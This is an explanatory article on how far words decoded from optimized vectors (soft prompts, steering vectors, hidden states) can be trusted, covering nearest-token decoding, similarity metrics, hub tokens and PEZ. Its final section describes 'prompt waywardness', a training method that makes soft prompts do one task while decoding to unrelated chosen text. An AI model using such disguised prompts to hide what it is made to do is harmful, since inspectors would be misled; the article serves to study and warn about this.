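# How far to trust decoding optimized continuous vectors back into words

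## What it means to read a vector as words

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It converts the text into vectors (ordered lists of numbers), transforms them in many steps, and converts the result into a prediction. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such models, often convert one of these vectors into words, hoping to learn what it means or does. A procedure that converts a vector into words is a *readout*.

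Some readouts need a single matrix multiplication, and others need a second language model trained for the job. Most return words for any vector, even a list of random numbers, so getting words out is not evidence that they are right. Judging the words requires knowing where the vector came from and which question they are meant to answer.

### From text to prediction

The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of $V$ tokens. A single word can take several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum". The model then looks up each token in its *embedding matrix* $E$, a table with $V$ rows and $d$ columns. Row $i$ is the input vector of token $i$ and has $d$ entries. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues,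 2025) lists $d$ = 4,096 and $V$ = 128,256 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. At each text position the model keeps one running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The value after layer $\ell$ is the *hidden state* $h_\ell$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as a plain sum, here in shortened notation:

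$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

The term $a_\ell$ comes from attention, which brings in material from earlier positions in the text. The term $m_\ell$ comes from a small network that works on each position separately. So a hidden state equals the token's input vector plus everything the layers have added since. (The formula leaves out the rescaling steps, called normalization, that transformers apply along the way.)

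*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the last step. The model multiplies the final hidden state by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which has one row of $d$ numbers for each token if one writes it the same way round as $E$. This gives $V$ scores, the *logits* $z = W_U h$, one per token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

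$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

Each token thus has two vectors, a row in $E$ for input and a row in $W_U$ for output. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that some models "tie" the two, using one matrix for both, while others learn them separately. In models with separate matrices, *Representational Capacity* (2026) found a token's two vectors to be largely orthogonal (at right angles). A vector in such a model can be close to the token *Paris* in one matrix but not in the other, so a readout has to specify which matrix it uses.

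### Where the vector came from

A language model computes a hidden state from a text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformer language models, two different texts almost surely give different hidden states at the last position. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero when training starts from ordinary random weights. Someone could still construct an exception by hand, and the proof does not cover coarse rounding of the numbers. Billions of comparisons across six models produced no collisions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) concludes that recovery therefore has a single correct answer, and that the difficulty is in computing it.

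Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm for recovering the input tokens from one layer's states at every position. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed state, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. Recovery from the last position's state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

A *sentence embedding* also comes from an existing text. An embedding model turns the whole text into one vector, mostly so that a search system can compare texts by meaning. Having one vector for the whole text instead of one per position makes decoding harder, but one can still compare the decoded text with the original and count the errors.

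An *optimized vector* has no such origin. Take the *soft prompt*, a sequence of vectors that stands in the input where token embeddings would normally stand. The trainer freezes the model's weights, puts a few adjustable vectors $p$ in front of the embeddings of each example input $x$, and measures how far the output of the model $M$ falls from the desired answer $y$. Gradient descent then changes $p$, and nothing else, in whatever direction reduces the error. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, write the goal as

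$$p^* = \arg\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\text{loss}(M(p + x),\, y)\big]$$

where the plus sign means placing one sequence before the other. The technique grew out of work on cheap adaptation. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) recounts that an early version, prefix tuning, matched full retraining on text-generation tasks while adjusting 0.1 percent as many parameters.

A *steering vector* acts further inside the model than a soft prompt. The researcher multiplies it by some strength, adds it to the hidden states at a chosen layer, and observes how the model's behavior changes. Some steering vectors are computed without optimization. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common recipe, which takes the average hidden state over one group of examples and subtracts the average over a contrasting group. Gradient descent can also produce steering vectors, and these share the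 soft prompt's difficulties.

There may be no correct text to recover. The rows of $E$ are $V$ isolated points in a space of $d$ dimensions, and gradient descent moves freely between them, so nothing makes it stop exactly on one. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a related result, that almost surely no prompt produces a hidden state steered by a random vector or by a difference of averages. A steering vector can be built to match another prompt's state at one position, but the two runs differ again at the next. The paper leaves open how *close* an ordinary prompt can come to the steered state. A text with much the same effect as an optimized vector may well exist, but it would be a substitute for the vector, with no original text to check it against.

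The other difficulty is that the training objective above scores only the effect of $p$, not its readability, and a great many different vectors can score equally well. Kuratov and colleagues trained single input vectors, each of which made a frozen model reproduce a particular 64-token passage without error, and repeated the training for the same passage from different random starting points. Two vectors for the same passage were often no more alike than vectors for different passages, and every straight line they checked between two vectors for the same passage included points that produced errors. A readout based on a vector's location could easily give different words for two vectors that have the same effect.

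### Near what, carrying what, doing what

"What does this vector mean?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One way to read a vector as words is to compare it with the rows of $E$ or $W_U$ under some measure of closeness and list the nearest tokens. This geometric comparison doesn't require running the model, and it always returns tokens, even when the best match is poor.

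One can ask what information somebody could recover from the vector by any method. Researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the hidden state. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

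One can also ask what the vector makes the model do. To find out, one has to insert the vector, remove it or swap it for another, and compare the outputs. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* points out that even a fixed steering vector has effects that depend on the hidden state it is added to and on the computation that follows. A claim about a vector's effect should therefore specify the model, where the vector is inserted and the range of inputs.

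An example from Lincroft and colleagues shows that different ways of reading a vector can give different words. They ran a model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and took the hidden state at the token "Tower" after layer 20. Its nearest token in the unembedding matrix was "France", and "Paris" was third. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the state also uniquely identifies the entire text up to and including "Tower". When Lincroft and colleagues copied the state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", so the nearest token did not match the state's effect on the output.

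The gap can be much wider with optimized vectors. In experiments by Kuratov and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens from a single input vector, at their threshold of 99 percent accuracy. It also reproduced up to 792 tokens of random words, so the model's knowledge of English cannot account for this. Nearest-token decoding, which replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is closest, would return only one token for the whole passage.

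Replacing a trained vector with its nearest token sometimes preserves most of its effect. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports on soft prompts for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Replacing each trained vector with its nearest text token or image patch kept most of the benefit of training. What these neighbors showed depended on what the vectors had to do in training. The nearest image patches showed the object in the query only when the experimenters had removed its name. When the name stayed in, the vectors acted as general task instructions. These results are about particular vectors, and researchers would have to run the substitution on other vectors to learn whether it works for them.

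### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the standard terms for judging such words. It calls an interpretation *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reaches its output. By extension, a readout of a vector is faithful if its words correctly state what the vector does or carries.

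A readout can make sense as text without describing what the vector does. Khashabi and colleagues trained a soft prompt with which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, sorted news articles by topic at 89.2 percent accuracy. The prompt's nearest tokens spelled out, word for word, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. The researchers had deliberately pushed the training toward that text, so the case shows that such a mismatch can happen but not how often it does. The decoded sentence is good English and describes a task someone might plausibly give a language model, so a reader couldn't tell from the wording that it is the wrong task.

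Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgment as a measure of faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an interpretation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the interpretation. They also argue against calling an interpretation simply faithful or unfaithful. Any interpretation is an approximation that loses something, so it is more useful to ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs. There is no settled way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that the existing tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

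In Khashabi and colleagues' example, the readout is wrong about the vector's effect. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a subtler failure, in which the words contain enough information to identify the right vector but wrongly describe what it does. Similarly, if every jar on a shelf has a different wrong label, each label still identifies its jar. A claim that a readout is faithful therefore needs to specify whether it is faithful about the vector's content or its effect.

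The table below sorts the main readouts by the question each answers most directly. The *logit lens* applies the final normalization and $W_U$ to a hidden state from an earlier layer. The *tuned lens* first applies a correction, learned separately for each layer, that brings the result closer to the model's final prediction. The *Jacobian lens* instead first multiplies the state by that layer's average linear effect on the final layer. *Embedding inversion* reconstructs the text behind a sentence embedding. One can also apply $W_U$ to a sentence embedding, but in a Llama-based example from *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026), the top tokens were mostly "the", "a" and punctuation until a filter brought up words such as "activations" and "representations". In *self-description*, a model receives the vector and generates text about the vector's meaning.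 *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) discusses InSPEcT, a method of this kind for soft prompts, and proposes training a separate model to translate them. The last column lists predicted effects, which only an intervention can confirm.

| Vector | Which tokens it lies near | What information it carries | What it makes the model do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Logit lens | Tuned lens (about the coming prediction); self-description | Jacobian lens |
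| Sentence embedding | Unembedding matrix, with filtering | Embedding inversion | Seldom asked, since the vector serves search |
| Soft prompt | Nearest-token decoding | Letting the model generate from it, if training stored a text there | Self-description; trained translator |
| Steering vector | Logit lens, applied to the vector itself | Self-description | Jacobian lens, applied to the vector itself |

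## Reading a soft prompt by its nearest tokens

The most direct way to read a soft prompt is nearest-token decoding, which treats each vector as a slightly displaced token embedding and looks up the closest token. This takes a few lines of code and no extra training, but the resulting words depend on several choices, including how to measure closeness.

### The procedure

In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained soft prompts for T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion parameters, and then tried to read them. Their standard prompt had 100 vectors, which they trained for 30,000 steps with the model frozen. They compared prompts whose vectors started as random numbers, as the embeddings of common tokens, or as the embeddings of the task's answer words (its *class labels*). The choice of starting values matters for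 interpreting the trained prompt.

To decode a trained prompt, one chooses a measure of closeness $D$, computes it between each prompt vector $p_i$ and every row of the embedding matrix $E$, and keeps the best match. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, define the decoded token in this way, here in the notation used above:

$$t_i = \arg\min_{t} D(E_t,\, p_i)$$

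It helps to keep several of the nearest tokens for each vector, because the nearest one alone doesn't show whether others were almost as close. Lester and colleagues looked at the top five for each position, which means 500 tokens for a 100-vector prompt. Reading the nearest token at each position from left to right gives a candidate text.

### The measure decides the answer

Three measures of nearness are common. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine similarity depends only on direction; it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, so it rises both with agreement in direction and with length.

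Suppose the prompt vector is $p = (2, 1)$ and the vocabulary has three tokens, $A = (2, 0)$, $B = (0.4, 0.2)$ and $C = (1, 5)$.

| Token | Distance to $p$ (smaller is closer) | Cosine with $p$ | Dot product with $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | **1.00** | 0.89 | 4 |
| $B$ | 1.79 | **1.00** | 1 |
| $C$ | 4.12 | 0.61 | **7** |

Each measure picks a different token. $A$ is nearest in space. $B$ points in exactly the same direction as $p$ but is only a fifth as long. $C$ points elsewhere and wins the dot product through sheer length. Expanding the squared distance shows where the disagreement comes from:

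$$\|p - e\|^2 = \|p\|^2 + \|e\|^2 - 2\,p \cdot e$$

The term $\|p\|^2$ is the same for every token embedding $e$, so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by the dot product minus half the embedding's squared length. Distance therefore penalizes tokens with long embeddings, the dot product favors them when they point in roughly the same direction as $p$, and cosine similarity ignores length. If all token embeddings had the same length, the three rankings would agree.

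Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) report in *Stolen Probability* that word vectors in the small language models they studied varied widely in length, while their angles to a reference vector fell in a narrow range. In a vocabulary like that, the tokens ranked nearest by dot product are largely those with long vectors.

Researchers have to choose how to measure which token is nearest, because the model's own workings don't settle it. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, point out that a language model compares its vectors with the vocabulary only when it predicts, through dot products with the unembedding matrix. At the input, the model doesn't search for the closest token. A soft prompt vector goes straight into the first layer, however far it is from any token's embedding. A decoded prompt is therefore hard to interpret if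 the researcher doesn't report the measure used.

### Tokens that are close to everything, and tokens that never win

Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and random points in such spaces tend to be almost equally far apart. In an example from Nielsen and colleagues, none of 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions was below 20, and most were near 25. When distances are this similar, a little noise can change which point is nearest. A point slightly closer than the rest to the average of the data becomes the nearest neighbor of many others. Such a point is called a *hub*, and Nielsen and colleagues use the term "nuisance hubs" for those whose closeness has no meaning.

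They tested five language models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that comparing the models' own vectors by Euclidean distance, including vocabulary vectors, generally produced nuisance hubs. They ran the vocabulary test on the unembedding matrix and expect the embedding matrix to behave similarly. Using cosine similarity doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives the same ranking as Euclidean distance after scaling every vector to length one. They advise making such comparisons only with a method that corrects for hubs.

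Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, found hubs (tokens close to many others) by accident while grouping the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models. Odd strings such as "EStreamFrame" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" kept appearing near the middle of unrelated groups. In GPT-J these tokens lie about 0.06 from the centroid, the average of all token embeddings, while a typical token lies 1.00 away. Two typical tokens at right angles to each other from the centroid are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, but a token near the centroid is only about 1 from either of them, so it is closer to each than most of the vocabulary is. The odd tokens were also among the closest by cosine to almost any token they tried.

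The pattern doesn't hold in every model. In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, the odd tokens tended to lie as far from the centroid as possible. A comment under the original post, *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, argues that the clustering is an artifact of how GPT-2 was trained. GPT-2 ties its input and output matrices, and training constantly pushes the output side never to predict tokens that don't occur in the text. Because the pattern varies, a list of hubs from one model can't be reused for another. One has to look for them in each model, for instance by decoding a few hundred random vectors and noting which tokens keep coming back.

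The dot product has the opposite defect, in that some tokens may never win at all. Add a fourth token to the example above, $D = (-3, -1)$. Now $B$ is a weighted average of the others:

$$B = 0.6\,A + 0.1\,C + 0.3\,D$$

The dot product of any vector with $B$ is then the same weighted average of its dot products with $A$, $C$ and $D$, so it cannot exceed the largest of those three. Even a prompt vector placed exactly on $B$ would decode as $C$, because its dot product is 1.4 with $C$ and 0.2 with $B$. Demeter and colleagues prove more generally that a token strictly inside the *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains all the token vectors, can never have the highest dot product.

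Using an approximate test, Demeter and colleagues found thousands of words that could never be the top prediction in models with 50 to 200 dimensions, though the effect weakened as the dimensions increased. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, built an exact test and ran it on 150 larger public models. They found no such tokens in the 7 language models, but 13 of the 143 translation models had some, which were rare and mostly junk.

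Tokens that can never rank first are therefore a minor worry, but dot products still heavily favor some tokens over others, even before the soft prompt is trained. The post *explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* describes an experiment that drew 3 million random directions and recorded which GPT-J token had the highest dot product with each. An even split would give each of the 50,257 tokens about 60 wins, but 510 tokens never won and one won 1,760 times. When randomly generated embeddings replaced GPT-J's, every token won between 16 and 146 times.

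### What Lester and colleagues saw

Lester and colleagues measured nearness by cosine and found that the five tokens nearest a prompt vector were often closely related words. One group was "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies"; another was "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". They found no such groups around random vectors from the embedding space, and concluded that training had given the prompts "word-like" representations.

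That comparison shows that the groups don't appear around just any vector, but not whether training produced them. A vector that starts at the token "technology" and hardly moves will still have variants of "technology" nearby after training, because they surround that token in the embedding matrix. Lester and colleagues initialized their standard prompts with class labels and filled the remaining positions with common tokens, so some of the groups could come from the initialization. Printing the same list for the untrained vectors would show which groups were there before training.

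When a prompt vector started on a class label, the label was often still among its nearest tokens after training, which may only mean that the vector stayed near its starting point. But labels also turned up in prompts that had started from random numbers, usually near several positions at once. Those labels can't be left over from the starting point, so training probably moved the vectors toward the words the model was supposed to output. This is the best evidence in the study that a nearest-token list can reflect something real about a prompt.

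The words "science", "technology" and "engineering" were often among the nearest tokens to prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. About a fifth of the BoolQ questions concern nature or science. Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt may work partly by setting a domain for the model, but say this needs more investigation. One obvious check is whether prompts for unrelated tasks lack these words.

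None of the prompts read as coherent text. In the 100-vector prompts, several positions often had the same nearest tokens, which Lester and colleagues attributed to spare capacity or to the lack of sequential structure. At best, the decoded words were unordered hints about science or technology, with no grammar to make them an instruction.

### Far from the vocabulary, or stuck near the start

Later work gives reasons to doubt even the hints that nearest tokens provide. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and warned that comparing them directly with text may be misleading.

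*The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) compared soft prompts with written instructions and worked examples. Both kinds of text caused a characteristic change in the model's sentence-level representations, peaking around layer 12, but soft prompts did not. The paper concludes that soft prompts work through fundamentally different mechanisms. Decoding a soft prompt into tokens assumes that its vectors act roughly as those tokens would, and this result also makes that assumption doubtful.

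A recent example shows what a list looks like when the vectors are far from any word. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) trained four vectors to make Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, behave as if someone had told it "Be concise." The prompt worked very well. It closed 97 percent of the gap between the model's output probabilities with and without the instruction. Its top tokens were "London", a Bengali word for "of individuals", a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate" and a Korean word for "became", all with cosines of about 0.09. (The same work goes on to ask the model itself what the prompt means.)

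Is 0.09 a weak match or no match? In $d$ dimensions, a vector in a random direction has cosines with individual tokens that scatter around zero, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of $V$ such cosines should come out near

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln V}{d}}$$

For Gemma 3 4B, which has 2,560 dimensions and about 262,000 tokens, the formula gives 0.10. This is slightly too high, and the formula assumes that token embeddings spread evenly in all directions, which real ones don't. Still, "London" matched the prompt only about as well as the nearest token would match a random vector, so the match is not a good reason to interpret the prompt through that word.

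The prompt's hidden states were also unusual. The same study passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct the model's hidden states on ordinary text. At layer 17, the reconstruction error was roughly 50 times that for random tokens. This varies by prompt, and one trained to make the model answer in Spanish was much closer to normal.

A high cosine can be just as uninformative. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* describes a small side experiment with four soft prompts of ten vectors each, trained for addition or multiplication with one-digit or two-digit numbers. With these prompts, the model solved 86 to 100 percent of new problems. The nearest token to all 40 vectors, by cosine, was the same rare musical symbol, at about 0.80 to 0.82. From the top token alone, a reader couldn't tell that the prompts were for arithmetic, let alone which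 operation each was trained on.

In that study's main experiments, on finding objects in images, each prompt vector started as the embedding of a single space. Training the prompts raised the average detection score considerably, but the text tokens nearest to the vectors were still close to those at the start. A prompt can therefore change the model's behavior substantially even when its list of nearest tokens looks blank.

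The study's detailed results don't support its claim, mentioned earlier, that replacing the trained vectors with their nearest tokens keeps most of the benefit. Across nine datasets, the average score was 8.9 without a prompt, 13.1 with the trained prompt and 9.9 with the nearest text tokens. The text tokens beat the unprompted model on six datasets, where they kept about a third of the gain, but two of those improvements were under one point, which counts as a tie by the paper's standard. The nearest image patches averaged 5.3, worse than no prompt, and on three datasets the model no longer produced usable detections.

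Replacing vectors with their nearest tokens failed completely for soft prompts that steer the language of the answer. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) trained 20 vectors, placed after the user's request, to imitate a steering vector that makes a model answer in German. With the trained vectors, two small models answered in German on 97 and 93 percent of 30 requests. When each vector was replaced with its nearest token by cosine similarity, neither model gave any German answers.

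Text can make a model answer in German. "Please answer in German" is an ordinary request, and when Akar searched directly over real tokens, at a higher steering strength, the resulting suffixes produced German answers 87 to 100 percent of the time in four models. Taking the nearest token at each position didn't find such a sequence. Rounding each vector separately ignores the vectors' combined effect and which errors the model is sensitive to.

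### Holding the prompt to real tokens

If rounding at the end destroys the prompt, one can round during training instead. PEZ, short for "Hard Prompts Made Easy", does this while still using gradients. It keeps two versions of the prompt, a continuous one that it adjusts and a rounded one that the model sees. Akar reproduces the algorithm, which runs as follows:

1. Start the continuous vectors on randomly chosen token embeddings.
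2. Replace each continuous vector with its nearest token embedding.
3. Run the model on a batch of examples with these real tokens as the prompt, and compute how the error would change if their embeddings moved slightly.
4. Apply that gradient to the continuous vectors, leaving the token embeddings as they are.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then round once more and return the tokens.

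PEZ keeps a continuous copy of the prompt because a single update can be too small to change the nearest token. If two tokens are at 0 and 1 on a line and each gradient step is 0.2 toward 1, a method that keeps only the rounded value moves from 0 to 0.2, rounds back to 0, and repeats this forever. In PEZ, the steps add up to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and at 0.6 the rounded version switches to the token at 1.

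A PEZ prompt consists of tokens, so nearest-token decoding recovers it exactly. However, the prompt may perform worse than a soft prompt, and its tokens may still make no sense together.

Patel and colleagues tested ordinary soft prompts and PEZ prompts, which are made of real tokens, on BoolQ. The best of five soft prompts reached 62 percent accuracy. The best PEZ prompt reached 38 percent, exactly what the model scored with no prompt. They take this as a sign that PEZ failed to converge, so the gap of 24 points is weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by using real tokens. About 62 percent of BoolQ questions also have the answer "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would score 62 percent and one that always said "no" would score 38 percent. The best soft prompt may therefore have raised accuracy without helping the model use the passages.

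The PEZ tokens weren't consistently more natural either. Patel and colleagues scored the decoded text by *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model (here GPT2-XL). Lower is more natural. With 100 tokens, PEZ scored 5.1 and the soft prompt's nearest tokens scored 6.1, but with 5 tokens, PEZ scored 8.1 and the nearest tokens scored 6.2. Natural text scored between 2.5 and 2.8.

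Their other experiment optimized for readability directly by penalizing prompts with high perplexity. It used RLPrompt, which trains a small network attached to a frozen language model to propose token sequences and rewards it for accuracy on a task, in this case sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Without the penalty, a typical five-token prompt was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", and accuracy was 0.81. With a mild penalty, accuracy fell to 0.71 and the sample prompt became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". These words are more common, but they have as little to do with film reviews as before. At 15 tokens, the penalty mostly produced repetition, with runs of "Site" and "Manager", and accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.69. Repeated words are easy to predict, so a prompt can have low perplexity without making sense.

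The two models that received the prompts in these experiments, T5-small and DistilGPT2, are very small. Each has fewer than 100 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the largest T5 tested by Lester and colleagues, who found that soft prompting is much weaker and more sensitive to its settings at small scale. The size of the trade-off in a current model could therefore be quite different.

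A comparison on an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model suggests that searching for prompts in text reduces the trade-off between readability and performance but does not eliminate it. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, class names alone gave an average detection score of 10.8, and a trained soft prompt raised it to 14.2. Two methods that search for good prompts in text reached 11.6 and 12.5, so the better one recovered half of the soft prompt's gain in words that a person can read and edit.

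Using a larger model isn't enough to make optimized token prompts readable. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2025) describes machine-generated prompts for six language models of different sizes and families as opaque. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected the output. A small but consistent share of the earlier tokens could be removed without loss, and were probably there only because the search had to fill a fixed number of positions. So a reader may not understand why a prompt works even when its words are exactly what the model receives.

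### What a nearest-token list is good for

The list of nearest tokens is a reasonable source of guesses. If class labels appear near vectors that started from random numbers, that is a reason to test whether the prompt specifies the possible answers. If words from one subject recur, the prompt may depend on that subject, which one can test by trying it on inputs from another. The test result then decides whether to accept the guess, which a person might also have made without the list.

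It also gives a cheap picture of where training has taken the vectors, provided one prints it for some other vectors too:

- the same prompt before training, to spot leftovers from initialization;
- random vectors of similar length, to spot hubs and to learn what cosine or distance chance produces;
- prompts trained for other tasks, to see whether the words have anything to do with this one.

If the conciseness prompt had come with the second comparison, readers would probably have ignored "London". The third would have immediately given them reason to dismiss the musical symbol. Anyone who publishes a list of nearest tokens should also give the closeness values, the measure and the matrix, and say whether they picked the interesting positions by hand.

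A word's absence from the list is no evidence that the prompt lacks the corresponding effect, as the conciseness and German prompts show. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* notes that the nearest tokens can even contradict the task, and the news-sorting prompt described earlier shows that a person can cause this deliberately. These limits matter most when someone is deciding whether a stranger's soft prompt is safe to use, and a harmless-looking list should not count in the prompt's favor.

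## Soft prompts that work while reading as unrelated text

A soft prompt's nearest tokens can mislead by accident, for instance when training leaves the starting tokens in place, or by design. Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts that did one task while their nearest tokens spelled out a text chosen beforehand, and called the mismatch *prompt waywardness*. The news-sorting prompt described earlier is one of theirs. They propose that such prompts exist for practically any text and task, and work almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length.

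### The hypothesis and the search

Take a frozen model $M$, a task with dataset $D$, and soft prompts of $L$ vectors. Let $\ell(p; D)$ be the average error with prompt $p$, let $p^*$ be the prompt with the lowest error in training, and let $\text{dec}(p)$ be the text that nearest-token decoding returns. The hypothesis is that for every $L$, $M$ and $D$ there is a small gap $\Delta$ such that, for *every* text $t$ of $L$ tokens, some soft prompt $\tilde p$ satisfies

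$$\big|\ell(\tilde p; D_{\text{test}}) - \ell(p^*; D_{\text{test}})\big| < \Delta \quad \text{and} \quad \text{dec}(\tilde p) = t$$

The gap may depend on the model, the task and the length, but once those are fixed, the same gap has to apply to every text, even one that contradicts the task. The hypothesis doesn't define "small", so experiments can only estimate the gap in particular cases.

To find wayward prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training objective:

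$$\tilde p = \arg\min_p \; \ell(p; D) + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \|p_i - E_{t_i}\|^2$$

Here $E_{t_i}$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token of the target text. The error term moves the vectors toward solving the task, while the penalty pulls each one toward the embedding of its token in the target text. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary soft prompt training, while a very large $\gamma$ puts the vectors on the token embeddings, so the model in effect receives the unrelated text and does the task badly. Setting $\gamma = 0.01$ gave a reasonable balance for every task and text.

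The main experiments used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on five classification tasks. The tasks were rating the sentiment of film reviews on two grades (SST-2) or five (SST-5), identifying the topic of a news item (AGNews), judging whether a sentence is subjective (Subj), and identifying what type of answer a question calls for (TREC). Of the 62 target texts, all unrelated to these tasks, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text that includes code. For each task and text, the researchers trained prompts with and without the penalty, using three random seeds. Both versions had the same length and started from the target text's embeddings.

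### What the disguise costs

| Task | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Relative loss (%) | Overlap with target text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 94.2 |
| AGNews | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 97.4 |
| Subj | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 95.9 |
| TREC | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3 | 86.1 |

The losses are relative, so the 2.3 percent for TREC means 2.3 percent of 88.0, or two points. Overlap is an F1 score, which combines the share of decoded words that are in the target text with the share of target words that are in the decoded text. It ignores punctuation, articles and word endings. A score of 94 percent or more usually means that one word differs.

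The words that differ from the target text can reveal the task. In one SST-5 example, "passive sheep" in the target text became "terrible sheep", and in another, "terrible" appeared in the middle of a line of program code. "Terrible" is a natural label for the lowest grade of film review. In a prompt for sorting news, "Category" replaced a word of the target text. These few published examples don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that an odd word in an otherwise smooth decoded text deserves attention.

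In all five tasks, accuracy fell more with instructions for other tasks than with random sentences. The average relative loss was about 2.2 percent for instructions and 0.6 percent for random sentences. Perhaps vectors close to an instruction keep a little of its effect, which interferes with the task. The paper includes no test of this.

Very short prompts were hard to disguise. On AGNews, prompts of four vectors reached less than 60 percent overlap with the target text. With seven or more vectors, the loss of accuracy was marginal, and with 14 or more, the overlap was nearly complete. Larger models lost less accuracy. On SST-2, the relative loss was 1.2 percent with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), 0.5 to 0.7 percent with the two middle sizes, and 0.2 percent with the largest (1.5 billion).

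Khashabi and colleagues found that soft prompts trained to decode to correct descriptions of their tasks performed about as well as those trained to decode to unrelated texts. They wrote five descriptions for each task and repeated the training with these as targets. The average relative loss was 1.6 percent with true descriptions and about 1.5 percent with unrelated texts, while average accuracy was 81.1 and 80.7 percent, respectively. True descriptions led to a smaller loss than unrelated texts on TREC and a larger one on Subj. So even when the decoded text describes the task correctly, the description may not be what makes the prompt work.

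### Why one text can cover many behaviors

Nearest-token decoding assigns every vector to a token, so it divides the space into regions, one for each token. In the three-token vocabulary from the previous section, with $A = (2, 0)$, $B = (0.4, 0.2)$ and $C = (1, 5)$, the closest token to $A$ is $B$, at a distance of 1.61. Any vector less than half that distance from $A$ is closer to $A$ than to the other tokens. The vectors $(2, 0.7)$ and $(2, -0.7)$ therefore both decode to $A$, as do infinitely many others.

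Khashabi and colleagues prove that every token has such a region under any true distance measure. In their experiments they decoded with the dot product, which isn't a distance, so the proof doesn't cover it. Under the dot product, a token can have no region at all, as the previous section showed. If it has one, the region is unlimited in size, because doubling a vector's length doubles all its dot products and leaves the ranking unchanged.

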